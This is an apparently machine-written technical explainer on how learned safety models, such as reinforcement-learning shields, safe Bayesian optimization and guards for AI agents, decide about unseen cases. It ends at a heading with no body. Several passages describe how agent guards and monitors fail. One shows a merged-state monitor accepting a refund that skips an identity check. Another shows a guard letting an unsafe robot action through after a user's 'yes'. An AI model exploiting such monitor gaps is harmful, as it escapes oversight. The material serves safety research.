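# Which unseen situations learned safety models block, and why

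## How a safety model decides about unseen cases

A learned safety model is a program, trained on examples, that permits or blocks a proposed action, state or text, such as a robot's next movement, a setting on a machine, a message to a chatbot or a command that an AI agent is about to run. Developers use one when they cannot write the danger down as a rule. They can code a 50 km/h speed limit in one line, but to keep an AI system from helping anyone build a weapon, they collect examples, label them safe or dangerous, and fit a model to the labels.

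A safety model can err by allowing something dangerous, which is a false permit, or by stopping something harmless, which is a false block. A developer can count both kinds of error on familiar material and retrain the model, but can't do so in advance for unseen situations. An unseen situation is any case that is not in the training data, even if it resembles cases that are. Deployed models encounter such cases constantly, since a camera hardly ever records exactly the same image twice.

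Training data alone can't determine how a safety model treats unseen cases. The outcome depends mostly on the model's inductive bias, the assumptions it uses to extend its data to those cases. When the data and these assumptions don't settle a case, the system uses a default decision, which may simply be a setting someone typed into a configuration file.

### Three rules for one log

Suppose a vehicle's log contains safe runs at 10, 20 and 30 km/h and one run at 60 km/h that ended in an accident. A learner might extract any of three rules from this log. The range rule permits only speeds between 10 and 30 km/h, the range of the safe runs. The midpoint rule permits only speeds below 45 km/h, halfway between the fastest safe run and the accident. The distance rule blocks only speeds within 10 km/h of the accident, from 50 to 70 km/h. All three rules classify every run in the log correctly,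 but they disagree about some speeds that aren't in it.

| Rule | 5 km/h | 40 km/h | 90 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range rule | block | block | block |
| Midpoint rule | permit | permit | block |
| Distance rule | permit | permit | permit |

If the real danger starts at 50, the range rule produces false blocks at 5 and 40, and the distance rule produces a false permit at 90. Most readers will have already rejected the distance rule because they know that faster is usually more dangerous, but the log doesn't contain that knowledge. If the same numbers were rotation rates for a motor that shakes itself apart near one resonant frequency, the distance rule would be the sensible choice.

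More data would separate the rules, but collecting it can be dangerous. A run at 40 tests the range rule against the other two, but separating the midpoint rule from the distance rule takes a run at a speed like 90, which may cause another accident. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) make the general point in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that an agent that can learn only by trying cannot predict whether an untried action could lead to paradise or disaster. In robotics, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) similarly call safe exploration without prior knowledge generally ill-posed in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, because nobody can certify any policy as safe without structural assumptions about how the system behaves.

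### Mitchell's argument

In a 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the classic argument that a learner with no bias cannot decide about unseen cases. Such a learner can express every possible division of cases into safe and dangerous, and after training it keeps every division that agrees with the data. For each remaining division that marks an unseen case as dangerous, another marks it as safe and is otherwise identical. The remaining divisions therefore split exactly in half on that case, and the learner has no basis for an answer.

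Suppose the vehicle's possible speeds are the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the log contains four of them, not including 90. Then 2^96 rules fit the log, of which 2^95 permit 90 and 2^95 block it. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove the general version in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. If there are n possible inputs, m of them observed, and k possible labels, then k^(n−m) functions fit the data, and exactly k^(n−m−1) of them assign each label to any given unobserved input.

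Experience with earlier problems can help a developer refine a bias, but it cannot be the root justification for it. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that learning which biases work is itself a learning problem, with whole tasks in place of single cases, so the same counting argument applies.

Assuming that the world is reasonably smooth removes the even split, because nearly all of those 2^96 rules flip absurdly between safe and dangerous from one speed to the next. But smoothness alone does not determine which prediction is right for an unseen case. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) show this with just two smooth curves in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* They trained a small neural network on the sine curve between −π and π, where a ninth-degree polynomial matches it almost exactly, and tested the network between π and 3π, where the two curves are far apart. A network given the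 raw number x had an error of 0.3% inside the training window and 155.9% outside it, while an otherwise identical network given sin x and cos x had an error of 0.3% in both places. The periodic inputs helped only because the true curve was periodic. The same predictions had an error of 99.8% when scored against the polynomial instead.

Testing on held-back data does not help much, because that data comes from the same window. Aguilar and colleagues give an upper limit on how reliably any method can choose between two such candidates when measurements are noisy. With n measurements, noise of standard deviation σ and an average gap of ε between the candidates inside the window, no test can guarantee the right choice with probability above Φ(√n·ε/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100 measurements, a gap of 0.01 and noise of 0.1, the limit is 69%, compared with 50% for a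 coin toss.

The bias can arise without anyone choosing it. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a paper on medical imaging, starts from the observation that models with similar validation accuracy can differ substantially on data unlike their training set, often only because they were trained with different random seeds.

### Learners that answer "I don't know"

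Perhaps a learner should decline to predict when the data don't settle the answer. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) gives the standard formal treatment. Its learner may return either a prediction or "I don't know". The chance that any prediction over the whole run is off by more than a tolerance ε must stay below δ. Each time the learner declines, it sees the outcome, perhaps with noise, and the total number of times it declines must stay under a fixed bound.

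Their simplest method for a finite list of hypotheses keeps every hypothesis that fits the outcomes seen so far and answers only when those hypotheses agree. With the three vehicle rules, it blocks at 55 because all three rules block there, although 55 is not in the log. At 40 the rules disagree, so it declines to answer. If it then learns that 40 is safe, it discards the range rule. The remaining two rules disagree at 90, so it declines again. If it learns that 90 is dangerous, only the midpoint rule remains. With N hypotheses and noise-free outcomes, the method can decline at most N−1 times, which is twice in this example.

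Mitchell's argument still applies to this method. If the list contains every possible rule, then for any speed outside the log, two surviving rules will disagree, so the learner declines to answer on everything it has not already seen. It can decide unseen cases only because someone has shortened the list, and its accuracy is guaranteed only if the true rule is still on it. Suppose the road is a motorway, where a vehicle crawling at 5 is a hazard. Once the range rule has been eliminated, both remaining rules permit 5, so the learner permits it without signalling any doubt. Li and colleagues left open the problem of how to adapt the method to lists that omit the true rule.

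Never guessing can also be a problem, because the learner may have to decline a very large number of cases. For rules that join conditions on n yes-or-no attributes by "and", a learner that may guess can find the rule with at most n+1 mistakes, while one that may not guess can be forced to decline a number of times that grows like 2^(n/2). With 40 attributes, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with on the order of a million refusals. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) studies learners that are allowed a limited number of mistakes and try to decline as rarely as they can.

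A safety model must also turn "I don't know" into a decision to permit, block or ask a person, while the robot is already moving or the user is waiting. In the route-finding example that introduces *Knows What It Knows*, the learner provisionally assumes that a road of unknown cost has zero cost, so it takes the road and learns the actual cost. This is a good default when the worst outcome is a slightly longer trip, but a dangerous one when the robot could crash.

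Asking a person about unseen cases is a partial solution. Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that in general an algorithm either keeps asking its mentor at a rate that never fades or, in the worst case, is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They avoid this result by assuming that the mentor's way of acting belongs to a learnable class and that advice carries over between similar situations. Under the second assumption, using the advice for situation x′ in situation x lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between them. If L were 0.01 per km/h, advice given at 30 km/h and applied at 40 km/h would add at most 10 percentage points of risk. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that must also earn reward, which likewise ask for help in unfamiliar states. But "unfamiliar"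 means far away under some measure of distance, so when the agent asks also depends on a bias.

### What each error costs

Suppose the model can attach a probability of danger, p, to a case. Write C_permit for the cost of a false permit and C_block for the cost of a false block, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Permitting then has an expected cost of p × C_permit, and blocking one of (1 − p) × C_block. Blocking is cheaper when

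(1 − p) × C_block < p × C_permit,

and solving for p gives the rule: block when

p > C_block / (C_block + C_permit).

If a false permit is 99 times as bad as a false block, the threshold for blocking is a probability of harm of 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. The rule is designed to block cases just above this threshold, even though about 99 of every 100 of them are harmless.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general form, in which correct decisions can also bring losses or gains, and notes that a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In Elkan's example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing an honest one. If it approves the payment, it loses the full amount when the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% when it is honest. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment if the probability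 of fraud is above about 3.8%, but a $100 payment only if it is above 15.5%. Using a single threshold for every case assumes that all false permits are equally bad.

If the model can also ask a person, asking has its own loss, C_ask. Asking has the lowest expected loss when p lies between C_ask/C_permit and 1 − C_ask/C_block. With losses of 99 for a false permit, 1 for a false block and 0.5 for a question, the model should permit below about 0.5%, ask from there up to 50%, and block above 50%. When both errors have a loss of 1, this reduces to a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates the rule as declining to decide whenever the probability lies between c and 1 − c, where c is the loss from declining.

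Recent systems include asking the user as an option between executing and refusing. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) trains a guard for AI agents with three outputs (execute, ask, refuse). The operator can adjust the threshold between executing and asking, but the guard always refuses when refusal is the most likely output. *CATWAY* (2026), on robot instructions, varies the penalty for asking from half to three times its base value. Over 852 decisions on unsafe instructions, one gate initially executed none and asked about 11, then executed one of those after a scripted "yes" from the user. Asking can therefore let an unsafe action through if the user confirms without checking.

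### Where the bias enters

The cost rule is only as good as p, and for an unseen case p comes largely from assumptions. They enter at four places.

How a safety model decides about an unseen case depends partly on its representation, meaning the features used to describe the case. If a log records only speed, the model cannot distinguish 40 on a dry road from 40 on ice, and no later step can recover the difference. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) gives an example with toy blocks. A small blue cube stays on the table and a small red sphere rolls off. A learner that describes blocks by size and colour will predict that a small blue sphere stays on the table, while one that describes them by shape will predict that it rolls off.

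The similarity rule also determines how far a model generalizes from one case. The distance rule used a reach of 10 around the accident. With a reach of 25, it would still fit the log perfectly, but it would block 40.

The prior is the weight each hypothesis has before any data arrive. Suppose the three vehicle rules are hypotheses about which speeds are dangerous, each with a weight of one third. All three fit the log equally well, so the log doesn't change their weights. The probability of danger is then one third at 5 and at 40, which only the range rule classifies as dangerous, and two thirds at 90. For 40 to meet a 1% threshold, the developer must have given the range rule a weight of no more than 1% before the first run. Spreading the weight evenly over all 2^100 conceivable rules isn't neutral either, because it gives every speed outside the log a one-half probability of danger. Whether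 the model blocks those speeds then depends only on the penalties for wrongly blocking and wrongly allowing them.

The last step is to apply the threshold, or the default if a case has no usable probability, for example because the model cannot read the input. With a 1% threshold, the model that weights its three rules equally blocks cases 5, 40 and 90. With a 50% threshold, which applies when wrongly blocking and wrongly permitting are equally bad, the same model with the same probabilities blocks only case 90.

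The eight cases below are arranged by these places. The first three are merged states in learned shields (representation), smoothness assumptions in safe Bayesian optimization (similarity), and pessimistic priors in shields and safety critics. The other five are camera-based safety filters, anomaly detectors, text guard models, content classifiers, and guards for AI agents, which come last because several of the places act together in them.

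## State merging in learned shields

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent chooses an action, the environment changes state, and the agent receives a reward, a number whose total it learns to increase. An untrained agent tries harmful actions as readily as useful ones. A shield is a safety model that blocks unsafe actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) distinguishes pre-shields, which give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, from post-shields, which replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it.

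Engineers usually compute a shield from a written safety rule and a model of the environment, which specifies where each action leads from each state. If the model is accurate and the rule is achievable, the shield makes no false permits. But writing the model takes expertise in specialised modelling languages, which Pranger and Könighofer describe as the requirement that remains now that software can handle the other steps. Learning the model from the agent's own log avoids this work, but the log covers only situations the agent has already met. The learning algorithm fills in the rest by state merging, treating two situations as one when nothing in the data distinguishes them.

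### From a log to a shield

In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) built a shield of this kind. They call it dynamic because their program rebuilds it regularly while the agent trains.

The program logs each episode as a sequence of actions and outcomes, and arranges the sequences in a prefix tree. The root is the starting situation, each branch is an action the agent has tried, and each node stands for one sequence of actions. Episodes that begin the same way share a path until they diverge. The tree reproduces the log exactly but gives no predictions for sequences outside it.

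The program merges nodes with a variant of RPNI (regular positive and negative inference), an algorithm from the early 1990s. RPNI works outward from the root, taking the shortest sequences first, and compares each node with those it has already kept. Two nodes are compatible if the log contains no continuation that led to different outcomes from them. RPNI merges each node into a compatible one if it can, and otherwise keeps it as a separate state. The model then applies what the agent experienced at either merged node to both. Merging can also link a branch back to an earlier node, which creates loops and lets the model make predictions for sequences of any length from a finite log.

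The program then treats the model as a game between the agent and the environment. An action is losing if the environment has some response after which the agent can no longer be sure of obeying the rule forever. The shield blocks losing actions. In Waga and colleagues' water-tank example, an open valve lets in 1 or 2 litres per step, the tank must not fill to 100 litres, and at least three steps must pass between changes of the valve. Opening the valve at 95 litres doesn't fill the tank at once, but it is a losing action because up to 6 litres can flow in before the valve can be closed.

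### A line with a wall

Suppose a robot stands on a line, and its log contains three results: one step left was fine, one step right was fine, and a second step right hit a wall. The prefix tree has four nodes, for the start, "left", "right" and "right, right".

RPNI keeps the start and then checks the node after "left". The robot has tried nothing from that node, so nothing in the log conflicts with the start, and RPNI merges the two. The node after "right" does conflict with the start, because a step right from that node hit the wall, while a step right from the start was fine. RPNI keeps this node as a separate state, "beside the wall". The last node comes after the collision, when the robot has already broken the rule, so it makes no difference where RPNI puts that node.

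In the finished model, a step left from the start leads back to the start. This merge causes a false block and can also cause a false permit. The shield treats "left, right, right" as "right, right" and blocks the last step, even though that step would take the robot to a spot one step right of the start, where it has already been safely. The model also predicts that any number of steps left is safe, which is wrong if there is a pit two steps to the left.

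More data can temporarily make such a shield worse. Suppose the robot falls into the pit, and "left, left" is logged as harmful. The node after "left" now conflicts with the start, so RPNI keeps it separate. But it doesn't conflict with the node after "right", because the robot has tried only "left" from the first node and only "right" from the second. RPNI merges those two nodes into one state in which left leads to the pit and right leads to the wall. Both opening moves lead to this state, so both are now losing, and the shield blocks them even though they are logged as fine. One more entry, that "left, right" was fine, would separate the two nodes and also correct the decision on "left, right, right".

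A more cautious learner could merge two nodes only when it has positive evidence that they are alike. With the original three results, it would keep the node after "left" separate and have no information about what follows it. Its default decision would then apply to both "left, left" and "left, right, right". The table shows the four combinations when there is a pit two steps to the left.

| Merging | Untried actions | "left, left" (pit) | "left, right, right" (safe) |
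|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | permit | false permit | false block at the last step |
| Greedy | block | false permit | false block at the first "right" |
| Only with evidence | permit | false permit | correct permit |
| Only with evidence | block | correct block | false block at the first step |

If a shield treats untried actions as unsafe, it must also block actions that lead only to states with no permitted move. With greedy merging, this happens beside the wall, where a step right is a collision and a step left is untried, so the shield must stop the robot from going there. Without merging, the shield blocks every move. Every branch of the tree ends at a node from which the robot has tried nothing, so these nodes are dead ends, and so is every node that leads only to dead ends, back to the root. Only a merge can create the loops that let the robot stay safe indefinitely, so a shield with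 this default needs some merging to permit any move.

### Evidence before merging, and a safe default

Waga and colleagues chose the combination in the third row of the table. They found greedy merging too aggressive early in training, when the log is short and contains few contradictions. The resulting shield could block exploration the agent needed.

Their remedy is a threshold called MinDepth. The program may merge two nodes only if the log contains a common sequence, longer than MinDepth, that the agent has followed from both with the same outcomes. Apart from a rounding step, the threshold is

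MinDepth = min((L_max − L_mean) / L_mean, 5),

where L_max is the longest permitted episode and L_mean is the average length so far. If episodes can last 200 steps and the average is 20, the formula gives 9, which the cap reduces to 5. When the average reaches 100, the threshold falls to 1. The program therefore demands less evidence as the agent survives longer. The formula can't distinguish an episode that was short because the agent crashed from one that was short because it reached its goal quickly, and the authors leave the choice of threshold to future work.

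The second change concerns untried actions. The original method for computing shields does not count an action with no recorded result as safe, so the shield blocks it. Waga and colleagues instead add an artificial state to the model, treat it as permanently safe, and make every untried action lead there. The shield still blocks an action if any recorded response to it led to a violation, even if the agent hasn't seen the other possible responses. They justify the change by a principle of minimum interference, which says that a shield should block an action only when there is evidence against it. The drawback is that the agent may discover each new kind of danger by running into it.

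### Why the guarantee may never apply

Waga and colleagues prove that the shield is safe if the learned model is an abstraction of the real system, meaning that any sequence of moves possible in the real system is also possible in the model, with the same outcomes. The shield permits only actions that keep every run of the model within the rule. Since every real run is also a run of the model, every real run obeys the rule.

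RPNI is certain to learn such a model once the log includes the characteristic set, a set of sequences with enough contradictions to prevent every wrong merge. But the agent collects its log while the shield blocks some of its actions, so it may never record those sequences.

The line shows how this can happen. Suppose there is no pit, and the line is open to the left. Starting one step further left changes the outcome only if the robot goes far enough right to reach the wall from one position but not the other. Any such route ends with two steps right in a row. After the greedy merge, the shield blocks the second step wherever the robot is, so the robot can never record the result that would correct the merge. It also can't return to the start once it has gone two steps left. MinDepth reduces this danger by delaying the merge, which gives the robot time to take the two steps and record the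 result.

The paper gives a weaker argument for safety in the limit. If the agent eventually tries every permitted action, and episodes are long enough to reach every state, the log will come to cover everything the shield permits. From then on, the shield blocks every unsafe action, so no false permit lasts forever. False blocks still can, and the argument sets no limit on the number of accidents before then.

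### Results in seven environments

Waga and colleagues compared their shield with no shield and with safe padding, a 2020 method that also learns a model during training but doesn't merge observations. Safe padding blocks actions that would bring the agent too close to places where something might go wrong. The researchers trained 30 agents with each method in each of seven simulated environments and counted the training episodes with undesired behaviour, such as hitting a wall or falling off a cliff. They then measured the safe rate of the best controller from each training run, which is the share of 30 episodes it completed without such behaviour.

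| Environment | Undesired training episodes: no shield | Safe padding | Dynamic shield | Final safe rate: no shield | Safe padding | Dynamic shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterTank | 1,884 | 1,892 | 177 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GridWorld | 6,996 | 7,322 | 5,623 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| CliffWalk | 1,493 | 1,529 | 478 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Taxi | 8,723 | 2,057 | 38 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
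| SelfDrivingCar | 6,403 | 6,455 | 5,662 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SideWalk | 374 | 428 | 273 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| CarRacing | 180 | 141 | 42 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The dynamic shield had the fewest undesired episodes in every environment, but the reduction ranged from 12% in SelfDrivingCar to more than 99% in Taxi. In Taxi, where the agent must collect and deliver a passenger without hitting barriers, the final controllers' safe rate also rose from 0.57 to 1.00, and their average reward rose from −148 to −93.

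In GridWorld, training became safer but the final controllers became worse. The agent must steer a robot across a five-by-five arena without touching the walls or a second robot, which moves at random. Undesired episodes during training fell by about a fifth, but the final controllers' safe rate fell from 0.80 to 0.73 and their average reward from 0.37 to 0.07. SideWalk followed a similar pattern, with the reward falling from 0.93 to 0.67. According to the paper, the shield had probably generalized too far from past accidents and blocked exploration the agents needed to learn the task.

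Results varied a lot between runs. The standard deviation of the GridWorld reward was 0.55 without a shield and 0.59 with one. Over 30 runs each, the drop of 0.30 is about two standard errors, which is fairly good evidence of a real loss. The reduction in undesired episodes in SideWalk is only about one standard error and could be chance.

The difference between Taxi and GridWorld may come from what each shield could observe. The Taxi shield received the taxi's position, so RPNI could distinguish two locations once the agent had tried the same move from both. The GridWorld shield received only whether the robot had hit a wall or the other robot. RPNI therefore had to distinguish positions by the collisions that followed, and the second robot's random moves increased the number of sequences RPNI needed. But a lack of position data can't be the whole explanation. In CliffWalk, where only the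 agent moves, the shield observed only safe moves, falls and arrivals at the goal, yet it cut undesired episodes by two thirds without hurting the final controllers.

Safe padding did slightly worse than no shield in five of the seven environments. Waga and colleagues give two reasons. Safe padding never merges observations, so an accident in one place rarely affects its decisions elsewhere. It also counts a state as safe only if every action there is harmless. It often had no safe actions to offer, and the agent then explored as if it had no shield. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the value of merging, because some of safe padding's poor results come from its strict definition of a safe state and from allowing every action when none qualifies as safe.

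### Merging on statistical similarity

RPNI requires that the same moves always have the same result. Waga and colleagues removed all randomness from their tasks except what the program could log as a move by the environment. On a slippery floor, where one action can have several results, identical positions would soon produce contradictory logs, and RPNI could never merge those positions.

Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, dealt with this by learning a model with probabilities. Their algorithm, IOALERGIA, builds a similar tree, counts how often each branch occurred, and merges two nodes if what followed them is not statistically different. A standard test for this purpose, derived from Hoeffding's inequality, treats two observed frequencies as compatible when they differ by less than

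(1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂) × √(½ ln(2/α)),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of visits and α is the significance level. With 10 visits to each node and α = 0.05, the limit is 0.86. A tile where the robot never slipped into a pit in ten attempts would count as similar to one where it slipped eight times. With 1,000 visits to each, the limit falls to 0.086. Such a test merges by default and needs data to keep two situations apart, just as greedy RPNI does.

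For each action, the shield of Tappler and colleagues computes the highest achievable probability of avoiding a pit over the next two steps. It blocks the action if that probability is less than 95% of the safest action's. For example, if the safest action has a 90% chance of avoiding a pit, the shield permits any action with a chance of at least 85.5%. Because the threshold is relative, the shield always permits at least the safest action.

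One approach to learning shields uses opposite defaults for untried actions during and after training. During training, an untried action leaves the model in its current state, so the shield treats the action as having no effect on safety. For the final shield, the proposed default is to treat every untried action as leading to a violation. This stricter default would prevent exploration during training, but may be desirable afterwards because it blocks behaviour the agent has not explored enough. The same log and merges can therefore produce opposite decisions about an unseen action, depending on the default.

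The training default is also a kind of merge, since it treats the situation after an untried action as the same as the one before it. If a robot beside the wall on the line stepped left for the first time, the model would still place it beside the wall. The shield would then block its next step right, although that step is safe.

Tappler and colleagues tested shielded and unshielded agents in 24 slippery gridworlds, made up of three layouts in eight sizes, with 30 repetitions of 30,000 training episodes. The layout made a large difference:

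- In the zigzag worlds, the straight route to the goal crosses slippery tiles beside pits. The shield changed little in the three smallest. In the fourth, shielded agents reached a positive average return after about 10,000 episodes, compared with 15,000 for unshielded ones. In the two largest, unshielded agents never learned to reach the goal consistently.
- In the slippery-shortcut worlds, the shield made almost no difference at any size. The agents found safe routes without it, perhaps because the pits were further from the best paths.
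- In the largest world with walls, shielded agents consistently reached the goal after about 18,000 episodes. Unshielded agents still hadn't done so after 30,000.

The shield received only the terrain under the agent and the directions of any neighbouring pits, so it could not distinguish between tiles that matched on both. In the larger worlds with walls, this kept the learned model smaller than the world, and the shield helped. In the three smallest, the model was slightly larger than the world and the shield made little difference. The paper explains that when different tiles look the same, the same action seems to have inconsistent results, and the algorithm adds states to account for them. Even in the largest zigzag world, where the shield helped on average, the number of violations varied widely between runs until the end of training. The paper suggests that some of the learned models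 had failed to capture information relevant to safety.

### Recent work on learning from traces

Later researchers have tried to control merging more directly. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns a task from demonstrations and represents it as an automaton, a network of states that accepts some sequences of events and rejects others. A planner then produces only behaviour that the automaton accepts. The method is a form of evidence-driven state merging, and a parameter α sets how aggressively it merges states.

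In one experiment, the algorithm received five demonstrations of a robot travelling to a charging station across a grid that contains lava, water and a drying carpet. The robot must not charge while wet. With α = 0.4, the learned automaton required a wet robot to cross the carpet before charging. It also required the robot to reach the charger one step after leaving the carpet, because every demonstration that included the carpet happened to end that way. If the demonstrator didn't intend this second requirement, the automaton would produce false blocks. With α = 4, the automaton learned from the same demonstrations only required the robot to reach the charger, so it would permit a wet robot to charge. How to choose α is an open problem, according to the paper.

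Writing the safety rule as a separate automaton and running it alongside the prefix tree avoids the second error. Each node then carries a safety state, such as "dry" or "wet", and the algorithm may merge two nodes only if their safety states match. If no demonstration breaks the rule, the finished automaton accepts no sequence that breaks it. This follows by induction, because the safety automaton can follow every path in the original tree, and merging two nodes with the same safety state preserves this property. With this restriction, even α = 4 produced a small automaton that kept the rule.

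The alternative is to learn without restrictions and remove unsafe sequences afterwards. This is also safe, but in the same experiment it produced a larger automaton (13 states) and distorted the probabilities that represent the demonstrator's preferences. The average error was 1.65 × 10⁻³, compared with 7.42 × 10⁻⁵ when the algorithm applied the restriction during merging. Both methods need a person to write the rule. They prevent the learned automaton from permitting charging while wet, but neither would help the robot on the line locate the wall.

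*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies a different use of logs. It assumes a known model of the environment and sets a limit on the overall probability of reaching a bad state. The shield first permits only the safest actions. It then works through a log of past choices, each recorded with the history that led to it, and adds a choice to the permitted set only if the worst behaviour the shield would then permit stays within the limit. The shield therefore blocks choices outside the log unless they are among the safest.

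The order of the log can affect which actions a shield blocks. Suppose an agent is sent at random to one of two rooms with equal probability, each room has one action that certainly leads to disaster, and the probability of disaster must not exceed 50%. An agent that takes the dangerous action in only one room stays within the limit, while one that takes it in both is certain to reach disaster. The shield's decision depends only on the room the agent is in. If it permits the dangerous action in both rooms, it exceeds the limit, and if it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with an agent that takes the dangerous action only there and was therefore within the limit. Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can be both safe and free of unnecessary blocks. When their method builds a shield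 from a log, it permits the dangerous action that appears first and blocks the other.

Since histories rarely repeat exactly, a shield that treats each one separately needs a very large log before it permits much. The paper therefore also introduces memoryless shields, which generalize faster because they merge all histories that end in the same state. Every addition must still pass the safety check, so in this setting merging can't make the shield exceed the limit if the known model is correct. Two other recent papers focus on uncertain probabilities. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, 2026) estimates them on a known transition graph, and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also covers unknown graphs.

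State merging also occurs in safety monitors for agents built on large language models. *ProbGuard* (2025) presents a monitor that learns transition probabilities between abstract states and intervenes when the predicted chance of staying safe falls below a threshold. Conditions in safety rules define the states, so the monitor treats two situations as the same if the same conditions hold in both.

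*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler merge. It reduces each step of an agent's run to a label such as "search" or "edit", and merges all nodes that the agent reached by the same last action. An agent with 24 kinds of action gets a model with 25 states. The researchers compared this method with older algorithms on twelve public datasets of observed runs, with no examples of forbidden sequences. Evidence-driven merging combined everything into a single state that accepts any sequence, because nothing in such data can show that a merge is wrong. RPNI kept up to tens of thousands of states and often ran out of time. RPNI still accepted 75% of runs from WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, after the researchers had shuffled their steps.

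Merging by last action rejected at least 99.9% of shuffled runs on the eight main datasets, but only 61% to 98% of runs with a single step deleted, depending on the dataset. It misses some deletions because the merge discards everything before the last action. Suppose a customer-service agent always checks a customer's identity, looks up the account and then issues a refund. If the agent has also sometimes looked up an account without an identity check, just to answer a question, the model will accept a refund without an identity check, because each pair of neighbouring steps has occurred before.

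A sequence can also be unfamiliar without being bad. Cho and colleagues found that how much of a run the automaton could follow was useless for predicting whether the run would fail. More detailed features, including how improbable each step was, predicted failure much better. On ATBench, the one dataset with safety labels, a classifier that used these features ranked an unsafe run above a safe one about 89% of the time. Their simple early-warning monitor for SWE-agent, a coding agent, had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed failures and false alarms) of 0.904 after about a third of each run. This was slightly worse than flagging every run, which would have scored 0.914 because 84% of the runs failed.

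## Smoothness assumptions in safe Bayesian optimization

A shield that merges states treats two situations as either identical or separate. When the choices are numbers, such as a controller's gain, a learner can instead assume that nearby settings have similar results and that the similarity fades with distance. Safe Bayesian optimization uses this assumption to decide which untried settings to permit. Before the first experiment, an engineer often has to specify how quickly the similarity fades.

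### Tuning without unsafe trials

Safe Bayesian optimization aims to improve a machine or a therapy by trial and error without ever trying an unsafe setting. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) tuned control software for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Their method needs no model of the drone, so the program has to try settings in flight. Some settings, such as high gains, can keep the drone close to its path on average but make it overshoot and break limits on the control inputs. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) also mention medical uses such as deep brain stimulation. In a medical use, the program adjusts the treatment and must keep the patient's comfort above a minimum.

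In the simplest version, an unknown function f gives the performance f(x) of each setting x. Every setting the program tries must satisfy f(x) ≥ h, where h is the safety limit. Each trial returns f(x) plus measurement noise.

The program needs at least one setting already known to be safe, which engineers can often get from a simulation or from experience. It then looks for the best setting it can reach from there through other safe settings. If another safe region lies beyond a band of dangerous settings, the program will generally never permit the settings in that region.

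### Gaussian processes, kernels and length scales

The usual model of f is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Before any measurements, it gives the value at each setting a normal distribution with some prior mean and variance. A kernel k(x, x′) specifies the covariance between the values at two settings. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, which with unit variance is

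k(x, x′) = exp(−d²/2ℓ²),

where d is the distance between the settings and ℓ is the length scale. The correlation is 0.88 at a distance of half a length scale, 0.61 at one, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. On a dial from 0 to 100 with a length scale of 10, the model expects settings 50 and 55 to give similar results, and treats 50 and 80 as practically unrelated. Kernels of the Matérn family, the other common choice, also fade with distance but allow rougher functions.

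Gaussian process regression updates this distribution with measurements. After one noise-free measurement y at x₀, with prior mean m and unit prior variance, the mean and variance at any setting x are

μ(x) = m + k(x, x₀) × (y − m),
σ²(x) = 1 − k(x, x₀)².

The mean equals the measurement at x₀, and the variance there is zero. Both return to their prior values far from x₀. With more measurements, the same calculation uses a matrix of kernel values for all pairs of measured settings.

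The formula for the variance doesn't include the measured value y, however many measurements there are. If the kernel is fixed, the model's uncertainty therefore depends only on where the program has measured, and is the same whether the measured values vary sharply or are all equal.

### SafeOpt's rule

Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced the best-known algorithm for this task, SafeOpt, in 2015. It calculates a lower confidence bound for each setting,

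l(x) = μ(x) − β × σ(x),

where β is a multiplier that controls how cautious the bound is. It also assumes a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how steeply f can change: f(x) and f(x′) differ by at most L times the distance between x and x′. SafeOpt permits a new setting x′ if some already permitted setting x satisfies

l(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The permitted region therefore grows outward from the known safe settings as measurements raise the lower bounds. SafeOpt next tries the most uncertain of the permitted settings that could be the best or could help extend the region.

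If L is correct, SafeOpt can permit an unsafe setting only if a lower bound l(x) is higher than the true value f(x). As long as l(x) ≤ f(x) at every permitted setting x, any newly permitted setting x′ has f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ l(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h. Whether the lower bounds are low enough depends on the kernel and the multiplier.

A variant popular in robotics drops L and permits any setting whose own lower bound is at or above the limit. It shows the effect of the length scale most directly.

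### One measurement and a wrong length scale

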